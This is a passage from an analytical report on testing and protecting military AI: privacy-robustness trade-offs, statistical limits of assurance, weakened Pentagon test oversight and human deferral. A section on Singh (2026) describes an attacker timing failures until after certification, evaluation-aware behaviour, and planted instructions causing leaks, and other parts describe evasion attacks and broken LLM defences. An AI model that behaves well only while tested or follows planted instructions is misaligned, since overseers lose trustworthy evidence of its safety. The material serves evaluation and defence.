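To test whether fragile features cause the protection, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They altered a photograph of one person imperceptibly until the model identified it as someone else, then trained the model to treat that identification as correct. The model learned to rely on the faint pattern more than on the visible face. They trained ten models and applied this treatment to five chosen at random. It reduced the share of reconstructions identified as the right person from 84% to 6.5%. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause than the formula.

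A model treated this way still identified 93.9% of ordinary photographs. But when an attacker could change each value by 0.00001, its accuracy fell to 11.9%, while an undefended model's stayed at 96.0%.

These alterations are far too small to paint on a launcher. Even the 0.0025 change is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which is about 0.004 for 256 levels. At the more usual test size of 0.031, nearly all the models scored zero, including the undefended ones. The experiments therefore show that robustness and resistance to inversion depend partly on the same features, but they do not measure how much worse a protected model would perform against camouflage. A defence that favours fragile features cannot reduce robustness to large alterations if the headquarters' model has none, but it could undo the benefit of adversarial training if the headquarters has already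 used it.

The measured trade-off also may not hold for differential privacy, which was not tested. Differential privacy limits each record's influence on the model to hide what is peculiar to that record, whereas model inversion reconstructs what is typical of a class. Limiting that influence does not require the model to rely more on faint textures than on outlines. The clipping and noise used in private training may still reduce robustness, but the figures of 0.31 to 5.4 points cannot be used to predict by how much.

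### Stronger attacks and a second scoring model

The original formula did not work for defences that disrupt the attacker's search for a good reconstruction. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) asked whether these defences had avoided the trade-off or had only defeated one particular attack. They changed the quantity the attack optimises and made its initial steps ten times as large.

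On the same set of faces, these simple changes raised the share of reconstructions identified as the right person from 10.5% to 69.2% for a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% for another called Trap-MID. The Trap-MID figure of 87.3% is higher than the original attack achieved against an undefended model. The deliberately fragile model stayed at 5.8%, but Smith and colleagues regard it as an experimental tool, not a practical defence.

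The result also depends on which recognition model judges the reconstructions. The team scored the same images again with one that had itself undergone adversarial training:

| Model under attack | Identified by the standard scoring model | Identified by the robust scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Mild adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

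Robust training reduced leakage when measured with the standard scoring model but roughly doubled it when measured with the robust one. Smith and colleagues don't treat either model's score as the true measure of leakage. The headquarters needs to know whether an enemy could learn something from a reconstructed image of a launcher, so testers should also show the reconstructions to experienced image analysts.

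With the stronger attacks and the robust score, a formula fitted only to undefended models and the original three defences predicted leakage reasonably well for other defences and training methods (R² = 0.74). This supports a general trade-off in face recognition, but the formula's typical error was about 16 percentage points, so engineers could not use it to approve a particular model. The study leaves open whether any practical defence can reduce leakage without losing robustness.

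### Seven hundred combinations

Military systems will probably need more than two protections. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 published protections against problems such as evasion, poisoning, leakage and model theft. Eleven had no public code, four worked on tables of data instead of images, and six had faults that the team could not repair. The team eventually got 11 to work together in its testing software and ran them in more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide.

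The software recorded interference when adding one technique changed a measure of accuracy or protection by more than 2%, and classed it as severe above 5%. Techniques applied before or during training interfered in more than 95% of their combinations, but this figure includes improvements. For example, removing unusual images before adversarial training improved the measures for both techniques by more than 5%. Sharma and colleagues accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation when they reproduced earlier results, so some of the milder interference may be due to chance.

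Their comparison with earlier research is more useful for judging harm because it counts a conflict only if at least one measure got worse. Eight of the 15 pairs conflicted, including both pairs that combined adversarial robustness with differential privacy. In three cases, earlier researchers had reported or predicted no conflict. At least some of those disagreements may come from different datasets or techniques, so engineers cannot safely assume that a pair that worked elsewhere will work on satellite images.

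The researchers also set epsilon to 50 in this test, which makes the mathematical privacy guarantee practically worthless. Lowering epsilon to 2 would give a stronger guarantee but require much more noise, so it might conflict more severely with robustness.

Some conflicts depend on when engineers apply a technique. Adversarial training interfered with fingerprinting, which checks whether a suspect model is a stolen copy, but a different robustness technique, added after training, did not. This gives the headquarters a reason to try cleaning the model's inputs before changing the model.

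The order in which protections are applied can also matter. One technique plants a secret trigger in the training images as an ownership mark, so the owner can later prove that someone stole the model. Another removes unusual training images. When researchers combined only these two, either order worked equally well. When they added adversarial training, the mark survived much better if they had removed the unusual images first. One possible reason is that removing unusual images second discards some of the marked ones, and adversarial training then weakens the remaining mark. At the headquarters, a trojan scanner might also report such a mark as an enemy's trigger, and a repair might erase it.

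Sharma and colleagues assume that combining threats creates no new kind of attack. An enemy could break that assumption by reconstructing a typical launcher from a stolen model and then designing camouflage to hide the features the reconstruction reveals. Testing leakage and camouflage separately would not measure how much the first attack helps the second.

### Spare models

Another way to resist attacks is to keep several different models that perform about equally well. If an enemy finds camouflage that fools one, the headquarters can switch to another without waiting for retraining. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea mainly on decision trees and other simple models. More varied collections were more accurate under attack, because an alteration that fooled one model often failed against another.

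But each model also gave an attacker another source of information about the same training data. In an experiment on criminal records, attackers reconstructed the data more accurately as the collection of models became more varied. Differential privacy has a similar problem. If developers train ten models on the same records, each with epsilon = 2, the simplest calculation gives a joint epsilon of 20.

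The headquarters can reduce this leakage by keeping the spare ninth and tenth models in secure storage, because an attacker learns nothing directly from models they never see. Regularly rotating models among partner nations would remove this protection, since a partner could save each version.

### Training for privacy and robustness together

The conflict may partly reflect the way engineers combine existing methods. Wu and colleagues designed a method, DP-CERT, that trains for both properties from the start:

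1. Make several copies of each training image and add random noise to each copy.
2. Calculate the update that the original and its copies would each produce, and average them.
3. Shrink that average to the usual privacy limit.
4. Add the results for the whole batch, add privacy noise and update the model.
5. When the model is in use, take a vote over many noisy copies of each new image.

Without the third step, the copies could multiply one image's influence. Averaging them first keeps the image and all its copies together within the limit for one record, so the copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. The final vote doesn't weaken it either, because the vote uses only the finished model and the new image.

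The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with epsilon = 3, starting from a network trained on public images:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correct and certified within a distance of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| Private only | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| Joint, with randomly altered copies | 87.6% | 41.8% |
| Joint, with adversarially altered copies | 87.9% | 44.3% |

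For a model that already has to be private, losing about two percentage points of ordinary accuracy to gain about 40 points of certified accuracy is worthwhile. Wu and colleagues recommend random copies because they did almost as well as adversarial ones and needed less computation.

The tradeoff looks worse for a headquarters that starts with an ordinary model. The error rate rises from about 5% to 12%. If false alarms rose in the same proportion, officers would review about 230 a day instead of 100. More than half of the test images still lack a correct, certified answer. The comparison does not include a model trained for certified robustness without privacy, so it doesn't show how much the privacy guarantee itself reduced robustness.

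A distance of 0.25 is so small that changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.005 would exceed it. The method shows that engineers can provide robustness and privacy guarantees in one model. However, the robustness guarantee does not come close to covering a change as large as a camouflage net, nor would the privacy guarantee protect the timetable of a satellite that took every training image.

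### Keeping the robust model out of reach

The headquarters can avoid part of the conflict by controlling who holds the model. In the Dartmouth experiments, the attacker had the entire model. If the headquarters keeps its most robust model on a guarded server and sends partners only approved flags, an outsider would have to steal the model before running that attack. Engineers can then accept more leakage from the model in exchange for better resistance to camouflage.

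A drone that must recognise launchers without a radio link cannot use a model kept on a server at headquarters. It has to carry the model, and an enemy who shoots the drone down may recover the model. Headquarters could give the drone a separate model trained only on commercial images, but that model would probably miss more launchers. Headquarters would then settle the conflict between robustness and secrecy by deciding where to accept more errors. The server also needs protection against insiders, as well as limits on queries because an attacker may learn something from answers alone.

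### What the research programmes cover

Four American research programmes have worked on separate parts of this problem. Two come from IARPA and two from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency:

| Programme | Agency | Main subject | Main failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | DARPA | Defending models against deceptive inputs and poisoned data | Wrong action and wrong inaction |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Finding hidden triggers in trained models | Wrong action and wrong inaction |
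| SAILS | IARPA | Preventing models from revealing their training data | Wrong disclosure |
| SABER | DARPA | Attacking AI-enabled battlefield systems to find their weaknesses | Mainly wrong action and wrong inaction |

GARD, which DARPA announced in 2019, produced shared software for testing defences. SAILS dealt with attacks such as membership inference and model inversion. Of the three, SABER comes closest to testing combined protections, because it aims to build a team that attacks complete systems under realistic conditions. Its scope includes both model theft and deception, so it could examine how a leak helps an enemy fool a system.

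None of the four appears to have published a target that requires one model to limit both wrong actions and wrong disclosures. Dividing the work made sense because researchers can measure progress more easily on one problem at a time. But a defence that wins a robustness competition may leak more, and one that wins a privacy competition may be easier to fool, without either competition revealing the problem.

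A combined requirement for the headquarters might be that one fixed version of the image model finds at least 17 of 20 camouflaged launchers, raises no more than 100 false alarms a day and resists membership inference. A membership inference attack that mislabels 1 in 1,000 outside images as training images should correctly identify no more than 1% of the training images.

Suppose version A finds 18 launchers but lets the attack identify 12% of its training images, while version B finds 13 and reveals only 0.5%. Each meets one requirement and fails another. A contractor who reported version A's detection rate alongside version B's leakage would appear to have met both. Testers would need to run every test on the same version, then let the attackers use everything they had extracted from it to design new camouflage.

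## How much testing can prove

A requirement that an image model find 17 of 20 camouflaged launchers and resist membership inference is useful only if testers can show that a particular model does both. Testers can try the model on data its developers have never seen, run simulations, attack it, test it in the field and study how it behaves in service. Each method reveals different failures. But showing that a serious failure is very rare takes more trials than most military programmes could run, and an intelligent enemy can make even those trials unreliable evidence of how the model will perform.

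### From withheld images to real use

The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI under realistic conditions. Like Britain's policy, it separates the data used for training, checking progress and testing the finished model. It adds a fourth set, which testers never share with the developers and which must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

Testing on withheld data shows how well a model handles similar images. The test becomes less informative each time developers learn their score and try again. Suppose a model that is slightly too unreliable has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers submit ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

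Simulation lets testers try conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage. Software could generate three million scenes for the headquarters' image model, with every kind of weather and net the programmers thought of. The results show only how the model performs in simulation, and running more scenes does not make the simulation more realistic. Testers have to recreate some scenes with real vehicles and check that the model makes the same mistakes.

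In red teaming, testers attack a system as an enemy would. The Pentagon's manual requires tests of poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction, which cover both wrong actions and wrong disclosures. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the team was not good enough. If ten teams each spend a month on the headquarters' system and none makes it leak, the result is closer to ten trials than to thousands, even if each team sent thousands of queries. It shows with 95% confidence only that another team of the same kind would succeed less than 26% of the time. That limit does not apply to an enemy intelligence service that can spend a year on the attack.

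Field trials test the whole chain, including the sensors, the display and officers who are tired. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a model may not match its operational performance, which is a good reason to hold such trials. But they are expensive, so few are held. Twenty days in the field without a wrong strike recommendation would still be consistent with a system that makes one on up to 14% of days.

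Monitoring in service is the only stage that includes the real enemy. The manual requires testers to help detect changes in the incoming data quickly and to help restore an earlier version if the system starts to go wrong. But monitoring finds failures only after they happen, and only if somebody notices them.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the headquarters wants its release filter to make fewer than one wrong release for every 100,000 passages it checks. Let p be the true rate of wrong releases. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them produce no wrong release is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a filter that only just breaks the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of such a clean result:

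(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

With p at 1 in 100,000, n comes to about 300,000. Equivalently, n clean trials give a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n. Any failures during the test raise the number of trials needed:

| Wrong releases during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 |

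Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 300,000, see one wrong release and then continue to 474,000, they give a bad filter a second chance to pass. A good filter can also fail the test. Even a filter ten times better than the limit, with one wrong release in a million passages, has a 26% chance of at least one wrong release in 300,000 trials.

If the headquarters checked 200 passages a day, it would take more than four years to collect 300,000. Software could replay old requests much faster, but someone would have to judge the results, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute per passage.

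Testers can avoid most of this work if they know how common sensitive passages are. If 1% of passages are sensitive, the filter meets its limit as long as it releases fewer than one in 1,000 of the sensitive ones. Testers can show this with only 3,000 trials on sensitive passages, provided the filter releases none of them. But if the sensitive share rises to 5% during an offensive, the same evidence supports an overall limit of only one in 20,000.

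To show that the image model meets the limit of about one false flag in a million objects, testers need three million objects without a false flag. The headquarters checks that many in about 300 days, but most are the same sheds and lorries day after day. If each object appears 30 times and the model treats it the same way every time, the three million checks count as only 100,000 separate trials. Testers could then show only that the false-flag rate is at most 30 in a million.

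### Confidence in two claims at once

Suppose testers show, with 95% confidence in each claim, that the filter makes few wrong releases and that the image model finds at least 85% of launchers. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a system that should fail, so the chance that at least one claim is wrong could be as high as 10%. The testers can therefore guarantee only 90% confidence in both claims together. If they make a separate 95% claim about each of the four errors, the guarantee falls to 80%.

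Correcting for this takes relatively few extra trials. For 95% confidence in two claims together, testers can require 97.5% confidence in each, which raises the number of clean trials for the filter from 300,000 to about 369,000. For four claims, they need 98.75% confidence in each, or about 438,000 clean trials. The correction assumes that every test used the same version of the system.

### Why extreme reliability is out of reach

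The limits above are far looser than civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the aviation limit would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years with 1,000 copies of the system running day and night.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether other evidence could establish what testing cannot. They reasoned that if a program has run for some period without failing, and engineers know little else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Careful development, mathematical proofs and experience with similar programs all justify more confidence. But a proof can start from a wrong specification, and nobody knows how to infer a failure rate of one in a billion from good working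 practices. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a requirement for fewer than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

Engineers have also tried to calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. In practice, separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Checking that the failures are independent enough takes about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. The headquarters would have the same problem if it claimed that its image and radar models almost never fail together.

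These arguments are still influential. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. These arguments don't rule out testing for the headquarters' looser limits, but they mean that nobody should believe a supplier who claims, on the basis of tests, that a targeting model will make only one mistake in a billion.

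### An enemy does not pick inputs at random

This arithmetic assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs and that one failure does not make the next more likely. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, breaks both assumptions. The attacker searches for a rare input that causes a failure and then uses it repeatedly. A filter that leaks on one passage in 100,000 in ordinary use may leak every time on the passage the attacker has found.

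The rule of three also applies to repeated attacks. If each random attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting a secret, an attacker who makes 300,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting queries can therefore improve security as much as lowering the failure rate. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts.

In 2025, researchers designed attacks to target published language-model defences and broke most of those they tested, including some that had stopped nearly every attack in their original evaluations. Those evaluations used a fixed list of attacks, but real attackers can try others. Certified robustness avoids this weakness for small changes to an image, but no comparable guarantee covers everything an enemy might write in an intercepted message.

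### Systems that behave until they pass

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) studied an attacker who waits until the test is over to act. Some car makers did something similar with "defeat devices", which cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road.

In Singh's setting, an evaluator watches a series of trials and issues a certificate once the record is good enough. The certificate is permanent, and nobody inspects the later trials. The attacker can interfere with the system throughout but does nothing until the evaluator has issued the certificate. Until then the system behaves exactly like one that nobody is attacking, so no statistical test can tell the difference. Singh's first theorem gives the number of failures that this attacker can expect to cause:

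v × E[max(n − S, 0)]

Here n is the total number of trials, S is the trial at which a system without an attacker would get its certificate, v is the failure rate while the attacker is active, and E is the average. The formula shows why a pass rate alone is uninformative. Two evaluators may pass the same share of systems, but the one who decides sooner leaves the attacker more trials.

Postponing the certificate doesn't solve this, because its purpose is to allow use afterwards. Suppose it permits H further trials without inspection, and a system without an attacker has at least a 1 − γ chance of getting it. If p is that system's normal failure rate, the attacker can cause, on average, at least this many extra failures:

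H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

The drafting model at the headquarters might pass 300,000 trials without a leak. The enemy then starts planting instructions in intercepted messages, and these instructions work 5% of the time. If a sound model has a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives about 47 extra leaks in the next 1,000 summaries. A longer test would not change this figure. Red teaming could reduce it by finding the instructions before the enemy uses them, so that developers can lower the 5% success rate, but it cannot show that the enemy has no more effective ones.

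According to a second theorem, the attacker's best plan is to wait until the system is certified and then attack every time, because attacks during the test can only delay the certificate. The theorem applies to a standard test in which each clean trial adds to a score, each failure subtracts from it, and the system passes when the score reaches a threshold. It assumes that each attack affects only the current trial and that the attacker can attack without limit.

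Singh tried the strategy on simulated robots coordinated by language models, using an attack that suppressed collision warnings. The system passed the test after three clean episodes. In 34 of the next 36 episodes, the robots received commands that brought them closer together than a set distance. The test was deliberately weak, meant to rule out only a failure rate of 88%, so the result does not show that a serious evaluator would be as easy to fool. In another simulated setting, ruling out a rise of one percentage point would have taken about 22,900 trials.

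In a better-controlled experiment, Singh tested GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, on simulated banking tasks. After each of 48 successful assessments, Singh ran the same four tasks with and without an attack. Security violations occurred in 96 of 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 unattacked tasks that produced a result. Newer models may resist this attack better, which would lower v but leave the formula unchanged.

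Keeping the certificate secret may give little protection. In one experiment, a language model acting as the attacker saw only an unreliable signal. The signal read "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, the attacker put the probability that the assessment was over at 7% before it ended and 74% after. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 for an attacker whose signal was random. However, some runs had no clear outcome, and when Singh counted those in the least favourable way, the difference in violations could have been zero.

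Singh's remedy is to keep monitoring and let the monitor revoke the certificate. The monitor compares the record with many possible failure rates and permanently stops the system once there is strong enough evidence that the failure rate has risen. In theory, the number of failures above a reference rate then grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials instead of in proportion to it. In live tests against an attacker who could see the monitor's calculations, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, partly because the monitor stopped work early. The average run carried out only about 12 tasks. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

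The monitor is poorly suited to catching wrong disclosures because it depends on a prompt and trustworthy report of every failure. Officers can count false flags, but they rarely find out about leaks. A headquarters that approves missile strikes also could not tolerate nearly four failures before a shutdown, though a bank might.

### Few launchers, secret images and doubtful labels

Military testers often have too few examples for these calculations to give much assurance. If the headquarters has three photographs of a new launcher and the model recognises all three, testers can say with 95% confidence only that it finds more than 37% of such launchers. Ten out of ten would raise this to 74%. Testers can build replicas or simulate more examples, but then they also have to show that the model responds to these as it would to real launchers.

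Secrecy limits who can check a test. Outside researchers cannot examine secret images, and a developer without clearance cannot see which ones the model got wrong. The test set also needs protection, because an enemy who learned which camouflage patterns it contained could choose a pattern that is not in it.

Testers may not know the right answers either. They usually label an image by studying it and other intelligence, and they make mistakes. Suppose they correctly label all 20 launchers in a day's images but also label one in 1,000 of the other objects, about 10 in all, as launchers. A perfect model would find the 20 real launchers but appear to miss a third of the roughly 30 labelled ones. Similarly, if the people judging releases notice only half of the leaks, 300,000 apparently clean trials support an upper limit on the leak rate of one in 50,000 instead of one in 100,000.

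The system may also change soon after the test. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models have made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, because these models do many tasks and change constantly. Testers can reuse their questions on a new version, but they can't rely on the old results. If the headquarters adopted a new model every 30 days, in line with the Pentagon's deployment target, testers would have to run 10,000 trials a day to repeat all 300,000 for each model.

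### A shared platform with hidden data

NIST (2026), the standards institute that ran the TrojAI tests, launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) platform in July, which deals with part of this problem. Organisations submit a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on data the developers never see and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers therefore can't train on the test data, and buyers can compare models on the same test.

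The platform is still very small. It opened with three tests and results from a single model, and participation is voluntary. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tests use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases, but the timing depends on capacity and interest. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks.

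NIST plans to protect submitted data as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that is sensitive but not secret, so the headquarters could not submit its satellite images. It could instead copy the arrangement on a classified network, where a neutral organisation would hold the images and several suppliers would submit models. That organisation should also limit how often each supplier can submit, or repeated scores will gradually reveal what the hidden data contains.

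NIST has also drafted a method for organisations that need to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the method's four stages, which lead from an organisation's objectives to a set of tests and tools. The headquarters could use such a method to base its tests on its four errors instead of on whatever benchmark is available.

### Guidance that omits language models

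The Pentagon's manual covers image recognition well. It requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its operators, and it lets them see the training data and technical details. But it explicitly excludes generative AI, and the Pentagon promises to update it once test procedures for such systems mature. The manual would therefore cover the headquarters' image model but not its drafting model, which is the more likely of the two to disclose a secret.

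The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and its companion volume on autonomous systems (2025) give guidance on earlier tests, during development. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have also sought a tool that can test models continuously, including AI agents and models under attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Such a tool could eventually help test the drafting model.

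### A smaller test office

The military services run most operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, independently oversees those tests and reports on the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 posts. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

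*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects. Its table of authorised civilian posts adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some of the posts it lost. A letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126, citing GAO.

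| | Before | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Budget | $348.7 million (fiscal 2025) | $336.1 million (fiscal 2026) |
| Budget request | | $112.4 million (fiscal 2027) |

The budget figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The two-thirds cut proposed for 2027 would be much larger than the 2026 cut if Congress accepts it.

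GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract. Their account comes from within the office that shrank, and GAO does not name a weapon that failed as a result. The account is still plausible, because each civilian post now covers about 3.8 programmes, up from 3.0, even though the list of programmes is shorter.

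Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026. The office would probably not independently oversee an AI system that the Pentagon bought through such a programme.

The office has also removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. These reports were already unclassified, although some test findings do need to stay secret because they can help an enemy. Partner nations have therefore lost a source of evidence for deciding whether to trust an American system.

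### What one test report should contain

A report on the headquarters' system should give the following measurements for one fixed version, including its thresholds, filters and access rules:

| Measurement | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Missed launchers | Number found and number tested for each terrain, season and launcher type, with a lower limit on the detection rate |
| False flags | Number per day and share of all flags, at the expected share of launchers |
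| Calibration | How often the model is right at scores near the strike threshold, and how often passages are sensitive near the release limit |
| Resistance to deception | Detection and false flags against camouflage and decoys, with the attackers' time, skills and knowledge of the system |
| Leaks from training data | Share of the most sensitive records that an attacker identifies at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1% |
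| Wrong releases | Number among sensitive passages, the share of passages that are sensitive, and the share of leaks that the judges notice |
| Leaks under attack | Success rate of planted instructions, and the number of attempts before the first success |
| Accumulated releases | Secrets that testers could work out from several weeks of permitted messages |
| Wrong withholding | Share of urgent warnings that the system blocked, shortened or delayed, and for how long |
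| Combined attacks | Detection after the attackers have used everything they extracted to design new camouflage |
| Joint confidence | The confidence that all the stated limits hold together, and the number of earlier versions that failed |
| Monitoring | How soon operators would notice each kind of failure, and which changes would require a new test |

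## What human review and deferral add

Even a system that does well on every line of such a report will make mistakes, and the headquarters relies on officers to catch them before a strike or a release. Officers cannot study all 10,000 objects a day, so the system has to choose which ones to show them. Deferral means that the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

### When the system should ask

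Suppose, as before, that a wrong strike counts as a loss of 50 and a missed launcher as a loss of 1. Reviewing an object takes time worth 0.05, and for now the reviewing officer is always right. If p is the probability that the object is a launcher, the expected losses are:

- 50 × (1 − p) if the system acts without review
- p if it stays silent
- 0.05 if it defers

Deferral has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a launcher is between 5% and 99.9%, because acting and staying silent then both have expected losses above 0.05. If the vehicle under the trees really has a 93% chance of being a launcher, the expected loss is 3.5 for acting, 0.93 for staying silent and 0.05 for deferral.

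That range can easily contain more cases than the officers can handle. The headquarters' model flags about 119 objects a day, of which 19 are launchers, so each flag has on average a 16% chance of being right and needs review. At ten minutes each, 119 reviews take about 20 hours. If the officers have only 12 hours between them, they can review 72. They miss the fewest launchers by skipping the 47 least likely objects, but if those have an average probability of 7%, they still miss about three launchers a day. The officers could instead spend six minutes on every flag, but they would probably make more mistakes.

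Reviewers' mistakes narrow the range of probabilities in which deferral makes sense. If an officer rejects 5% of launchers and approves 1% of false flags, the expected loss from deferring is 0.05 + 0.05p + 0.5 × (1 − p), and deferral is the best choice only when p is between 38% and 99.8%. For a typical flag, with p at 16%, the expected loss from review would be about three times that from ignoring the object, because most of these flags are false and each wrong approval does as much harm as 50 misses. Even an officer who never rejected a launcher would have to approve fewer than one false flag in 380 to make reviewing such flags worthwhile. Officers can do better if they are free to ask for another image instead of approving or rejecting.

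### How a system detects that it should defer

The simplest signal for deferring to a human is the model's own confidence score. The system defers when this score falls within a set range, which works only if the scores are calibrated.

Unfamiliar-input detection flags images unlike the model's training images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before it gives an answer. Engineers can store the lists for the training images and measure how far a new image's list is from the nearest ones. If they choose a cut-off that 1% of ordinary images exceed, the check adds at most 100 objects a day to the officers' queue. On the first snowy day it might add thousands, but commanders would at least know to stop relying on the model. The check may miss a good plywood decoy of a launcher, because the decoy may look just like the launchers in the training images.

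Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide which answers the system cannot yet rule out:

1. Collect labelled images that the model has not trained on, including, say, 99 launchers.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to "launcher" for each of the 99, and take the fifth lowest as the cut-off for that label.
3. Set a cut-off for "not a launcher" in the same way, using the other objects.
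4. For each new image, keep every label whose probability reaches its cut-off.
5. Decide if exactly one label remains, and defer if both or neither do.

If new launchers resemble the 99, there is at least a 95% chance that the system will keep the label "launcher" for the next one. Fewer than 95% of the objects left with only that label may be launchers, because other objects are much more common. Engineers also need a separate cut-off for each label. With one cut-off for all objects, the system could meet a 95% guarantee overall while ruling out "launcher" for every real launcher, since launchers are only 0.2% of the total.

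An evasion attack can defeat all three methods. The 1% pixel change that misled the simple model earlier left a 20% probability of a launcher, so the system would still defer to an officer. Changing each pixel by 2% cuts the probability to about 0.4%, so the system does not defer and no officer reviews the image. An attacker therefore has good reason to aim for a confident mistake. If the attacker knows about the unfamiliar-input check, they can search for a change that also keeps the image close to familiar ones. The conformal guarantee no longer applies either, because the altered image does not resemble the launchers used to set the cut-off.

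Officers could also review a random sample of the objects that the system did not flag. If they checked 50 a day, they would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing any particular hidden launcher. Sampling would help them estimate how often the system is confidently wrong, but would rarely catch a mistake in time.

### Reviewers who share the system's mistakes

Review works best when the officer and the system make different mistakes. Suppose the system raises 100 false flags in a day and an officer wrongly approves 10% of them. Ten get through, and if a second officer with the same error rate checks those independently, only one does. Now suppose 30 of the 100 come from outdated entries in a database that the system and both officers rely on. The first officer approves those 30 and seven others, and the second still lets through about 31. Adding more officers who rely on the same database would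 not bring the number below 30.

Human reviewers seem to have shared the same outdated information before the Minab school strike. Albergotti reported that they would normally have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they had noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for software to compare satellite images from different dates, but the outdated information gave them little reason to suspect one. A current photograph or a search of public websites would have helped more than another reviewer.

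The same principle applies when people and AI work together on other tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a statistical analysis showing that the best way to combine their answers depends on how well calibrated their confidence is and how much their skills overlap.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from enemy. Human errors and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings also contributed.

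The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

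Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people take advice from AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each image. In most trials, participants then received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more trusting of AI than either none or a lot. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer after good advice is sensible.

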